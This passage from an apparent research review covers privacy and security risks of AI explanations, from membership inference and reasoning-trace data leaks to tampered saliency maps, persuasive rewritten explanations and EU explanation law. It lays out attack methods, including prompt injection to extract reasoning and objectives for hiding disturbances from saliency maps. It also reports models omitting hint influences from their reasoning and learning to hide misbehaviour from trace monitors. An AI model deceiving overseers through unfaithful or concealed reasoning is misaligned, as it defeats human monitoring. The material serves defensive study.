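Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether gradient explanations give membership away. Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundary away from the examples it learns from. Far from the boundary, a small change to the input barely affects the prediction, so every feature has a gradient near zero. Records the model has never seen are more often near the boundary, where some gradients are large. The attack therefore measures how widely the feature-importance scores vary,

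Var(φ) = Σᵢ (φᵢ − μ)²,

where φᵢ is the score for feature i and μ is the average score. If the variance is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. Scores of (0.1, −0.1, 0) have a variance of 0.02, while scores of (2, −1, 0.5) have a variance of 4.5. With a threshold of 1, the attacker would guess that the model trained on the first record but not the second. To set the threshold, the attacker can train similar models on other data and see which value works best. With three such models, the attack was almost as accurate as with the best possible threshold.

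Half the records in each test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack did better on two tables, one of shoppers' purchases and one of hospital stays in Texas. It failed on two sets of images, where the variance fluctuated too much from one image to the next.

It also failed on two other tables, one of census incomes and one of diabetic patients, so the difference between tables and images doesn't fully explain the results. The models for these two tables had hardly overfitted. The census model, for example, was 85% accurate on both its training data and new records, while the Texas model was 98% accurate on its training data and 52% on new records. But overfitting alone wasn't enough for the attack to work, because the attack failed on an image model that had overfitted even more. The number of features also mattered. In artificial data with 100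 features or fewer, the size of the gradients was almost unrelated to membership.

Explanations often did not help attackers identify training records. An attacker who knows a record's correct label and the model's probabilities can compute the loss, which measures how wrong the model was and tends to be lower for training records. Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that explanations revealed anything beyond the loss. Explanations are therefore most useful to an attacker when the service returns only a label and an explanation. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) replaces the simple threshold with a likelihood ratio and doesn't need the correct labels. The general attack that this method builds on can require a lot of computation, since according to *DeepLeak* (2026) it trains hundreds of extra models for each record.

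The risk depends on the kind of explanation. Shokri and colleagues' attack did no better than guessing when it used LIME or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. But they tested LIME only on small samples. On the purchase data, the ordinary gradient attack also failed with samples that small, so only the Texas result suggests that LIME is safer. The researchers suspect that LIME and SmoothGrad leak less because these methods query the model with unrealistic inputs, which may also make the explanations less faithful.

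Explanations that show influential training examples leak far more, because a training record often appears in the explanation of the model's prediction for that record. Shokri and colleagues recovered almost all of some datasets by querying repeatedly. Members of minorities were at higher risk, since unusual records tend to have more influence on the model.

### What nobody has tested

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack that doesn't use explanations, on agents that learned from private recordings of states and actions. The attacks that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed use eight types of explanation, but none is a reasoning trace or an explanation of an agent. Nobody therefore seems to have tested whether a saliency map of an agent, a ranking of its critical time steps or a language model's reasoning trace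 makes it easier to infer membership in the training data.

The answer hardly matters for an agent trained entirely in a simulator, because the training data doesn't describe real people, but it would matter for an agent that learned from patients' records how to adjust drug doses. A researcher could run the same attack on such an agent with and without its explanations.

### A discreet answer with a leaky trace

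*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) gives an example of the other leak, using invented patients. A hospital's online assistant, which runs on the open Swiss language model Apertus 8B, has three patients' records in its prompt and a rule against giving anyone another patient's data. A patient logged in as Emilie Mayor gives a wrong social security number for Olivier Droz and asks the assistant to correct it. In its reasoning, the model writes out Droz's correct number and concludes that it must politely refuse. It then refuses without including the number in its answer.

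Someone who checked only the answers would find nothing wrong. But Mayor has the number if the website displays the reasoning, and even if it doesn't, the number may still be in a log that other people can read. The model did even worse with its reasoning turned off. It declined to correct the number, then gave the real one in the same reply.

The harm depends on who reads the trace. Oksuz and colleagues recommend stating who sends the query, whose data could be exposed and who the attacker is. In the hospital example, Mayor is both the user and the attacker, so showing the trace to the user leaks the data to the attacker. A personal assistant's trace that mentions the user's own age reveals nothing new if only the user sees it.

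### How *Leaky Thoughts* counted leaks

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) studied language models acting as personal assistants that deal with outsiders for their users. They invented 20 people, each with 26 items of data such as age, medication and favourite food. The model's prompt contained one person's profile and a task, such as booking a restaurant. The model then received a request for one item. Some requests were appropriate, such as a doctor's office asking for the user's age, and others weren't. With eight tasks, this made 4,160 prompts. The researchers also had every model carry out tasks on simulated websites, with up to ten actions per task.

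A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, extracted personal data from the answer and the trace separately, and the researchers compared the extracted data with the profile. They measured usefulness as the share of appropriate items that the assistant gave, and privacy as the share of cases without an inappropriate leak.

Researchers tested 13 open-weight models with between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters. Five were ordinary models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and eight were reasoning models. They prompted the reasoning models to write placeholders such as "<name>" in their traces instead of real data. Six of the eight followed this instruction in fewer than 1% of traces, and DeepSeek-R1, which followed it most often, did so in about 5%. Between 19% and 78% of traces contained real data.

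Green and colleagues tested longer reasoning by setting the length of the trace in three of the models. When a model was about to stop early, they inserted a phrase such as "But, wait" to keep it going. Increasing the length from 175 to 1,050 tokens raised the privacy of the answers by an average of 9.85 percentage points, but it also raised the share of traces containing private data by an average of 12.35 points. Two models also became less useful, by 7.8 and 3.5 points, because they withheld data they should have shared. The inserted phrases encourage a model to reconsider its decision, so a model that reasons at length without them might not become more cautious.

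### How much does the trace add?

Private data in a reasoning trace causes harm only if the wrong person sees it. Green and colleagues found that reasoning accidentally leaked into the answer in 5.55% of cases on average, and in 26.4% of cases for the worst model, s1.

They also tested a prompt injection that tried to make the model repeat its reasoning. The data in these traces came from the prompt, so an attacker could try to extract the prompt instead. In 24.7% of cases, the extracted reasoning contained at least one item missing from the extracted prompt. This figure doesn't isolate how much the reasoning adds, because it leaves out cases where the prompt revealed more than the reasoning, and a second attempt to extract the prompt might also have revealed something new.

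*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested four models on 1,000 tasks where an agent could infer something sensitive by combining results from several tools. Of the 4,000 replies, 2,855 leaked in both the answer and the trace, 402 only in the answer and 440 only in the trace. Someone who saw only the answers would therefore find a leak in 81% of cases, and seeing the traces as well would raise that to 92%.

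Reasoning traces add more leaks when a model's answers leak less. Otroshi Shahreza tested four families of reasoning models and found that between 3% and 49% of replies leaked only in the trace. Olmo 3.1 32B rarely leaked in its answers, but 50% of its replies exposed protected records in the answer or the trace. Turning reasoning on for Qwen3 8B lowered the share of answers that leaked from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked in the answer or the trace. For Apertus 8B, it raised the share of answers that leaked from 69% to 79%, and 87% of replies leaked in one or the other.

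*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including two closed ones, Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average leakage from 52.3% to 86.3%. Both prompts asked for the personal data directly, but the step-by-step prompt also required the reply to follow a set structure, so the increase may come partly from the change in wording.

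### Hiding the trace

Some providers already hide reasoning traces. This doesn't reduce the model's performance on the task, because the model can still use real data. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, hiding the traces perfectly would have lowered exposure from 65% to 42% for Qwen3 8B, but only from 87% to 79% for Apertus 8B.

Hiding a model's reasoning rarely protects it completely, since parts of it can appear in the answer and logs may preserve it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) also reports recovering hidden reasoning from commercial models and finding privacy leaks in it.

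An answer can also reveal what the hidden reasoning found. Otroshi Shahreza asked Qwen3 32B whether particular people had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning on, the model refused to answer for 75% of the people who had a diagnosis and 25% of those who didn't. It answered "no" for most of the others without a diagnosis. A refusal therefore suggested that the person had a diagnosis, although a filter for personal data would catch neither a refusal nor a plain "no".

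### Removing private data from the reasoning

The easiest approach is to tell the model to keep personal data out of its reasoning, but evidence conflicts on whether this works. Otroshi Shahreza found that such an instruction didn't significantly reduce trace-only leaks in any model he tested. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) reports that prompting helped stronger models, while weaker ones needed fine-tuning.

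Green and colleagues tried editing the trace instead. Their method, RANA, lets the model finish reasoning, replaces any personal data with placeholders, and then has the model write its answer. The table shows the scores before and after RANA as percentages.

| Model | Traces with private data, before RANA | Usefulness | Privacy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 52 | 85 → 72 | 72 → 78 |
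| R1-Llama-70B | 53 | 85 → 70 | 89 → 92 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 54 | 82 → 67 | 88 → 92 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 51 | 76 → 64 | 92 → 94 |
| QwQ-32B | 55 | 80 → 78 | 87 → 87 |
| s1-32B | 19 | 77 → 67 | 86 → 86 |
| s1.1-32B | 78 | 86 → 83 | 68 → 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49 | 61 → 66 | 95 → 95 |

On average, RANA lowered usefulness by about 8 points and raised the privacy of answers by about 3. These figures understate its value because the privacy score doesn't count its main benefit, a cleaner trace. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 lost little or no usefulness, apparently because they take personal data from the prompt when they answer and largely ignore the trace. RANA also needs a reliable detector. Ahrend and colleagues compared four kinds, from fixed patterns to a second language model, and none was best for every model. If the detector runs on another company's servers, that company also receives the private data.

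In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow instructions while they reason. Puerto had also worked on *Leaky Thoughts*. The training examples were mostly maths problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as writing it as a list, and contained no privacy rules. The method uses one set of small weight adjustments for the reasoning and another for the answer. Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, it raised privacy scores by about 22 points on average in each of two tests. The researchers acknowledge that it can make models less useful. They also cite research showing that models can learn to hide misbehaviour when training penalises it in their traces. Their own training applies no such penalty, but a developer who relies on traces to monitor a model should check that the traces remain informative.

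The hospital would do better to keep other patients' records out of the prompt. If the website checks who has logged in and loads only that patient's record, the model can't reveal Droz's number in its answer, in its trace or through the way it refuses. The hospital should also delete old traces that contain other people's data. When Otroshi Shahreza removed the protected record from the prompt but left the earlier reasoning in the conversation, Olmo 3 7B repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 cases.

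A personal assistant is harder to protect this way because it needs the user's age for one booking and not for the next. Hiding its reasoning trace from outsiders is a sensible first step because it doesn't affect the task. Removing personal data from the trace as well makes sense where a leak would do serious harm, provided the developer first measures how much less useful this makes that particular model.

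## Explanations that mislead the people who read them

Most of the attacks described so far use an explanation to harm a model or its owner. An attack on an explanation instead harms the person who relies on it. Researchers have altered the saliency maps of game-playing agents and written persuasive explanations for a language model's wrong answers. Language models leave important influences out of their written reasoning even when nobody has tampered with it.

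### Hiding a disturbance from a saliency map

For an agent, a pure attack on the explanation would change the state s slightly, to s′, so that

argmaxₐ π(a|s′) = argmaxₐ π(a|s) while I(s′) ≠ I(s),

where I is the saliency map. The action would stay the same and only the map would change.

In *Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations*, Huai, Sun and colleagues (2020) present what they call the first attacks on explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents. Both of their attacks aim to keep the agent's total reward about the same so that its owner notices nothing, but neither requires the action to stay the same.

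The input attack makes the agent take a wrong action and tries to stop the saliency map from revealing why. The attacker, who has white-box access, designs one patch of pixels in advance and puts it in the same part of the screen each time. To find the patch, the attacker minimises the average over many steps of

π(aₜ|s̃ₜ) + λ exp(I(s̃ₜ) ⊙ M),

where s̃ₜ is the screen with the patch, aₜ is the action the agent would have taken without it, and M is a mask that keeps only the map's scores inside the patch. The first term makes the original action less likely. The second lowers the importance that the map gives to the patch, so that the map highlights other parts of the screen.

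The attacker then picks the moments when a wrong action does the least harm, which is the opposite of the strategically-timed attack on Pong. The method computes the variance of the Q values across actions and attacks at the 10% of steps where it is lowest. If up, down and stay all have a Q value of 0.5, the variance is zero and all three moves are equally good. With values of 1, 0 and −1, the variance is 1 and a mistake could do much more harm.

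Huai and colleagues experimented with Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The patch usually covered a 40 × 40 corner of the screen, a quarter of the 80 × 80 image that some of the agents saw. The agents earned nearly as much reward as without an attack. When the attacker instead targeted the 10% of steps with the highest variance, the reward fell much further.

The evidence that the attack deceives the saliency map is much weaker. It consists of one Pong picture, in which a smaller patch made the agent move up instead of down and the map didn't highlight the patch. Huai and colleagues don't show the map for a patch designed without the second term, so the map might not have highlighted that patch either. They also describe the map as showing which pixels affect the agent's estimate of the state's value, and these may not be the pixels that affect its action.

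They also prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose, but it is too loose to guarantee that the attack goes unnoticed. With their discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 9,900 times the largest change the attack makes to the next-state probabilities. The expected total reward can't change by more than 200 in any case, so the limit is informative only if the change in probabilities is below about 0.02.

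The attack also fits poorly with the example Huai and colleagues give, in which a hospital system recommends the wrong treatment for a patient with sepsis and gives a misleading explanation. Their attack targets moments when the decision hardly matters. An attacker who wanted to harm the patient would target moments when it matters more, and the outcome would then be harder to hide.

### Retraining an agent to change its map

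The second attack targets people who download a trained agent instead of training their own. The attacker takes a working agent, retrains it so that its saliency maps change, and offers it for download. The attacker doesn't need the original training data, because running the agent produces enough new data. For an agent that estimates Q values, the retraining minimises

(usual training error) + λ · average over steps of Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ),

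where the sum covers the k pixels that the original agent's map ranked highest. The first part keeps the agent playing well, and the second pushes down the importance of those pixels.

The retrained agents played about as well as the originals in all three games. Huai and colleagues compared the top 706 pixels, a tenth of the 84 × 84 screen, before and after retraining. In Pong, only about 10% of the original top pixels were still in the top 706. That is the average overlap expected by chance, so the original ranking had essentially disappeared.

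Some of this change might have happened without the attack, because gradient maps are noisy and ordinary retraining could also reorder the pixels. Huai and colleagues report an agent's reward without the attack, but not how much retraining without the extra term changes an agent's map.

It is also unclear whether the new map is wrong. A map that doesn't highlight the ball is misleading only if the retrained agent still relies on the ball to play. The experiments don't include the usual fidelity test, which would settle this by hiding the ball from the retrained agent and measuring how much worse it plays.

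No later study appears to have repeated these attacks or tested a defence against them. The closest recent evidence comes from *ARB4WM* (2026), which attacked the observations of four agents from the Dreamer family in a simulated reaching task. The attacks changed the agents' saliency maps and in some cases spread the highlights over broader areas. These changes were a side effect of disturbing the agents, and the paper compares the maps on a single frame. Still, the result suggests that investigators shouldn't expect an attacked agent's maps to look normal.

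### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Most users of language models never see a saliency map, but they do read explanations in prose. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studies an attacker who can rewrite a model's explanation but not its answer. Someone who controlled the software between a financial assistant and its website might be able to do this. When the assistant gives bad advice, the attacker can make it sound better supported.

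Fan and colleagues varied four features of the explanations.

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Reasoning mode | what-if comparison, most influential facts, analogy or example, step-by-step reasoning, statement of uncertainty, reframing of the question, bare statement |
| Evidence type | citations and statistics, equation or proof, no outside evidence |
| Communication style | flattering, empathetic, neutral |
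| Presentation format | visual emphasis (such as bold text, lists or emoji), plain prose |

This gives 126 possible combinations, though equations appeared only in mathematics and logic questions. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the explanations for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions in random order. The AI gave the right answer with a valid explanation in ten of them, and a wrong answer with a plausible explanation in the other 30.

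One sample question is about what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI chooses "upward movement of the epiglottis", compares the epiglottis to a smart lid that covers the airway, and cites a well-known physiology textbook with its ISBN. The answer is wrong because the epiglottis folds down, although the comparison to a lid is reasonable.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave a reason for the rating. Fan and colleagues define the trust miscalibration gap as

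ΔT = (average trust with a wrong answer) − (average trust with a right answer).

If people could always tell right answers from wrong ones, the gap would be strongly negative. A gap near zero means they trusted both equally.

### How much trust survived

| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings for wrong answers | Trust, wrong answer | Trust, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
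| Own knowledge | 19.9% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| General trust or distrust of AI | 14.4% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

The paper's main finding, that people trusted both kinds of explanation almost equally, comes from the first row, which covers people who based their rating on the explanation. Their trust in wrong answers was 99% as high as their trust in right ones. Across all the ratings, trust averaged about 4.43 for wrong answers and 4.81 for right ones, which makes trust in wrong answers about 92% as high. The overall figure is safer to use because participants chose the reason for their rating after seeing the explanation, and those who noticed an error may have been more likely to give a different reason.

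Even so, a difference of less than 0.4 points on a seven-point scale is small when one answer is right and the other is wrong.

### When wrong answers kept the most trust

| Type of question | Trust, wrong answer | Trust, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low difficulty | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium difficulty | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| High difficulty | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
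| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

People noticed wrong answers to easy questions but not to hard ones, where they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in medicine and business. Fan and colleagues suggest that people depend more on an explanation when they can't check the answer. This is plausible, but it would explain equal trust in right and wrong answers better than higher trust in wrong ones. Perhaps the right answer to a hard question often looks less likely to someone who doesn't know the subject.

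Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or sympathy. The most persuasive combination used step-by-step reasoning, citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis, and had a gap of +0.91. Fan and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations work best when they resemble expert communication.

The ranking of particular combinations is less reliable than the general pattern. Of the 20 combinations ranked as the ten most and ten least persuasive, 15 used equations. There were 42 combinations with equations and only 826 ratings of wrong answers in mathematics and logic, so these combinations averaged at most about 20 ratings each. With so few ratings, some combinations will rank at the top or bottom by chance.

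Fan and colleagues also report that people with more education resisted misleading explanations better, but the trust ratings don't support this. Participants with a high school diploma rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.37 on average, and those with a bachelor's or master's degree rated it at 4.38. The more educated participants were better at recognising right answers, which they rated about 4.95, compared with 4.63 for those with a high school diploma.

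The pattern for age is also uneven. The gap was smallest for people aged 18 to 24, but those aged 55 to 64 rated wrong answers highest, at 4.75 on average. People aged 65 or over seemed the most sceptical, but there were only five of them.

### Does stated trust predict reliance?

Participants in the survey rated how much they trusted the explanation, but they weren't asked whether they would accept the answer and never had to choose one themselves. Someone might find an explanation clear and still reject its conclusion, or reluctantly accept an answer because they had nothing better. The ratings therefore can't show how many people would make a mistake because of the explanations. Shefin and colleagues came closer to measuring reliance, because their participants had to choose between two agents.

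The study also can't measure the explanation gain, because every answer came with some explanation. A better experiment would first ask people for their own answer, then show them a wrong one from the AI, with or without a persuasive explanation, and count how many switched to it. A useful third condition would be an explanation written without intent to deceive.

The 205 participants came from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 84 were under 25. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that trained professionals might respond differently. Doctors may catch medical errors that students miss, and would have more reason to check.

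Two features of the design bias the results in opposite directions. Three-quarters of the AI's answers were wrong, far more than most people would tolerate in a real product, so participants may have become suspicious. Their trust fell during the survey, but only by about 0.2 points. The survey also warned people who left the page, and the researchers excluded nine who did so more than five times. This kept participants attentive but discouraged them from looking up the answer. Fan and colleagues expect misleading explanations to work at least as well in more complex settings, but that seems doubtful where people can easily check a claim.

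### What written reasoning leaves out

A language model's explanation can mislead people even when there is no attacker. To test this, researchers add a misleading hint to a question, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer to B, an accurate explanation should mention it.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model. It searched the reasoning trace and the final answer separately for references to the hint.

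| Where the model mentioned the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The hint went unmentioned in the answer in 67% of cases, but in both the answer and the reasoning trace in only about 12%. Hiding reasoning traces helps protect personal data and makes a model harder to copy, but it also removes the text most likely to mention what influenced the model.

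The true rate of disclosure may be lower because the test looked for keywords, and a trace can mention a hint without admitting that it affected the answer. For example, a model might write that the professor's opinion is irrelevant and still choose the professor's answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) shows that estimates of how faithful written reasoning is depend heavily on the method of measurement. A Claude Sonnet model acting as the judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a method that combined text patterns with a second language model rated 82.6% as faithful. The gap was widest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. Models were also less likely to acknowledge hints based on social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule, and the results varied considerably between model families. A single figure for faithfulness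 would therefore be misleading.

These omissions can mislead attackers too, because someone who studied a model's answers to learn what influences it would miss most of the hints in this experiment. But, as with a misleading saliency map, an attacker can test for influences directly, here by adding a hint to a question and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Comparing explanations

Comparing several explanation methods is one of the few remedies with experimental support. Baniecki and Biecek describe a test on an image classifier in which an attacker altered a picture and made one method's explanation map resemble that of a different picture. The average map from three other methods changed much less. An attacker who knew about the comparison could try to deceive all the methods at once, which should be harder.

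The same check might expose the agent that Huai and colleagues retrained. They attacked gradient-based maps, so an owner could compare these with a map made by blurring parts of the screen. A difference would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove tampering, because explanation methods often give different results without any attack, as SHAP and LIME did on the botnet detector.

Another approach is to train the model so that its explanations are harder to manipulate. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) does this with ATEX, which is meant to keep a model's feature-importance maps stable when someone alters the input. This wouldn't protect someone who downloads a model from the attacker, because the attacker controls its training. Baniecki and Biecek note that researchers still disagree about whether to fix the explanation methods or the models.

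The Atari experiments by Atrey and colleagues showed that looking carefully at a saliency map cannot replace testing it. Baniecki and Biecek also cite research showing that people who judge explanations by eye can prefer methods whose results only look convincing.

### Checking evidence and showing uncertainty

Fan and colleagues propose several defences for written explanations but test none of them. A system could check every citation and number against a database and mark the ones it can't verify. This should catch invented sources, but the system would also need to check whether each source supports the claim it is cited for. The textbook in the epiglottis example is real, so a check that only confirmed the source exists would approve the citation and might make the wrong answer more convincing.

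They also suggest stating the model's uncertainty and giving stronger warnings for hard questions and high-risk subjects. But an attacker who can rewrite the explanation can also write "65% confident" into it, and a statement of uncertainty was one of the seven reasoning modes in their own misleading explanations. The estimate would therefore have to come from a separate system and appear in a part of the screen that the attacker can't change.

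They also propose restricting explanations to fixed templates, which would give an attacker fewer ways to persuade readers. The templates would also make honest explanations less helpful, because someone asking about a diagnosis needs a different kind of explanation from someone asking about a tax rule.

Their results suggest a simpler measure, in which a system could ask people for their own answer before showing the AI's, so that they compare the explanation with something they already think. Participants who relied on their own knowledge trusted right answers 1.29 points more than wrong ones, by far the largest difference for any of the three main reasons. Asking first would help least with hard questions, where people know little and misleading explanations were most effective.

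## Laws that require explanations and what they allow to be withheld

A company can protect a system by hiding its explanations only if the law allows it. European Union law requires companies to explain some AI systems and also to secure them against attack, so it is a good test of whether the two duties conflict. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, including a right to information about automated decisions.

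### What the AI Act requires

These duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes two groups of such systems. Annex III lists systems by use, such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws or a safety component of such a product. A Pong agent is in neither group, but an agent that adjusts drug doses could count as a medical device under Annex I.

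The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it, from its deployer, which uses it. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's text of the amended Act, requires providers to tell deployers enough to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state how accurate, robust and secure the system was in testing, and name any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change this. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The Article doesn't prescribe a method, so a provider can probably comply without supplying gradients or saliency maps.

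The list of circumstances that weaken a system could help an attacker more than many explanations would. If a robot's manual warned that it becomes unstable when one joint sensor gives wrong readings, anyone who obtained the manual would know which sensor to attack. The provider must give this information to deployers, but not to the public.

Article 15 covers security, and its current wording appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. High-risk systems must resist unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and "confidentiality attacks". Flipped preference labels are an example of the first, and altered observations are an example of the second. The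 Article doesn't define "confidentiality attacks", but the term would presumably cover copying a model or inferring who was in its training data.

Article 15 doesn't mention explanations. If an attacker changes an agent's saliency map but not its action, the Article applies only if the map counts as one of the system's outputs. The Article deals with accidental errors and faults separately from attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction between adversarial and non-adversarial causes of unexpected outputs. Forcing random actions at an agent's critical time steps tests for both kinds of cause, since it also resembles a hardware fault.

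*Article 86*, also in the Commission's text, gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover critical infrastructure or the products in Annex I, and other laws can restrict it.

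### When these duties apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, information for interpreting outputs | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
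| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | No one in particular, but the instructions must state the system's accuracy | Same dates |
| Article 86, explanation of a decision | Deployer | The person affected | 2 August 2026, on its wording |
| GDPR, information about an automated decision | The organisation that controls the data | The person the data describes | Already applies |

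It is unclear whether someone refused a loan today could rely on Article 86, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but not the Article itself.

If a provider puts a system on the market before the high-risk rules apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged credit-scoring system without its provider ever having to meet Articles 13 and 15. The exemption refers to the whole Act, so Article 86 might not apply to these systems either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

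The Omnibus also changed how industrial robots and other machinery are regulated. The Commission must add matching requirements to the separate machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The judgment on credit scores and trade secrets

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

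A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the case, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it gave her also suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal. The agency claimed that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her more.

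An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the scoring formula, her value for each factor, and the exact ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information. Together, these would have given her much of what she needed to copy the scoring rule.

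The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. But a company can't refuse to explain a decision because the process is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

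If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An authority or court could therefore order a company to disclose details it would prefer to keep secret.

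### A loan decision made with a language model

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. The model reads Maria's application form and bank statements, writes a reasoning trace and recommends refusal. If the software then refuses the loan automatically, Maria has the GDPR right. If an employee considers the recommendation and makes the decision, the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 could. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

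The bank might write: "We used your income, your debts and your payments over the past year. An AI model recommended refusal mainly because debt repayments take 45% of your income. If they took less than 35%, it would have recommended approval." A reply like this could plausibly satisfy either law, though it might need more detail.

| Information | Does the bank have to give it to Maria? |
|---|---|
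| Which of her data it used | Yes |
| The main reasons, and the model's part in the decision | Yes |
| How different data would have changed the result | Not always, but a court may accept this as the explanation |
| Any credit score or profile it made of her | Yes, under her right to see her own data |
| The model's weights or gradients | Not as part of an ordinary explanation |
| The full reasoning trace | Probably not, though she may have a right to what it says about her |
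| A scoring formula that the bank calls a trade secret | The authority or court decides |
| Other applicants' records | The authority or court decides |

The reasoning trace is the least certain case, because the judgment doesn't discuss language models. A long trace would probably fail as an explanation for the same reason that a description of every step does. But if the trace describes Maria as financially unreliable, the statement may be her personal data, and the Court held that people can see the credit profiles companies make of them.

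The requirement to explain what the system actually did is a bigger problem for the bank. Language models often leave important influences out of their answers, so the bank can't safely copy the model's account into its letter. It could instead rerun the application several times with lower repayments, and then with other details changed. If lower repayments made no difference but a different postcode did, the letter would be false. The bank can run this test even if the model's provider hides the weights and the trace.

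A persuasive explanation could also mislead an employee who makes the final decision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

### Would Maria's explanation help an attacker?

| Attack | What the attacker used | Would Maria receive it? |
|---|---|---|
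| Forcing an agent's mistakes | A ranking of time steps, learned from thousands of games or a long run in a simulator | No |
| Copying a classifier from gradients | Exact gradients for inputs of the copier's choice | No |
| Copying a classifier from counterfactuals | Many examples of changes that would reverse the decision | Perhaps one, about her own application |
| Copying a language model | Thousands of full reasoning traces | No |
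| Weakening a model's refusals | The model's weights | No |

Of the information used in these attacks, only the counterfactuals closely resemble what the law may require. The other attacks used far more detailed information, which the attacker usually computed or collected without an explanation from the owner. Maria also gets an explanation of one real decision, while the attackers who copied models chose their inputs and sent as many as they needed.

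### Does the law force companies to expose their systems?

Companies have some reason to worry that explanations will reveal simple scoring rules. If a bank approves applicants whose income minus twice their debt exceeds a fixed amount, two refused applicants with exact counterfactuals could work out the rule together, provided they knew its general form. The bank could make this harder by rounding its figures, but not so much that the advice became wrong. An applicant who learns which figure matters most may also be tempted to lie about it, much as an attacker could change the field a botnet detector relies on.

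The objection is much weaker for language models and reinforcement learning agents. A language model has billions of parameters, and a few sentences about one loan reveal very little about them. A company creates a greater risk if it goes beyond its legal duty, for example by offering an online tool that gives instant counterfactuals for invented applicants. Someone trying to copy the model could then collect thousands of counterfactuals without making a real application.

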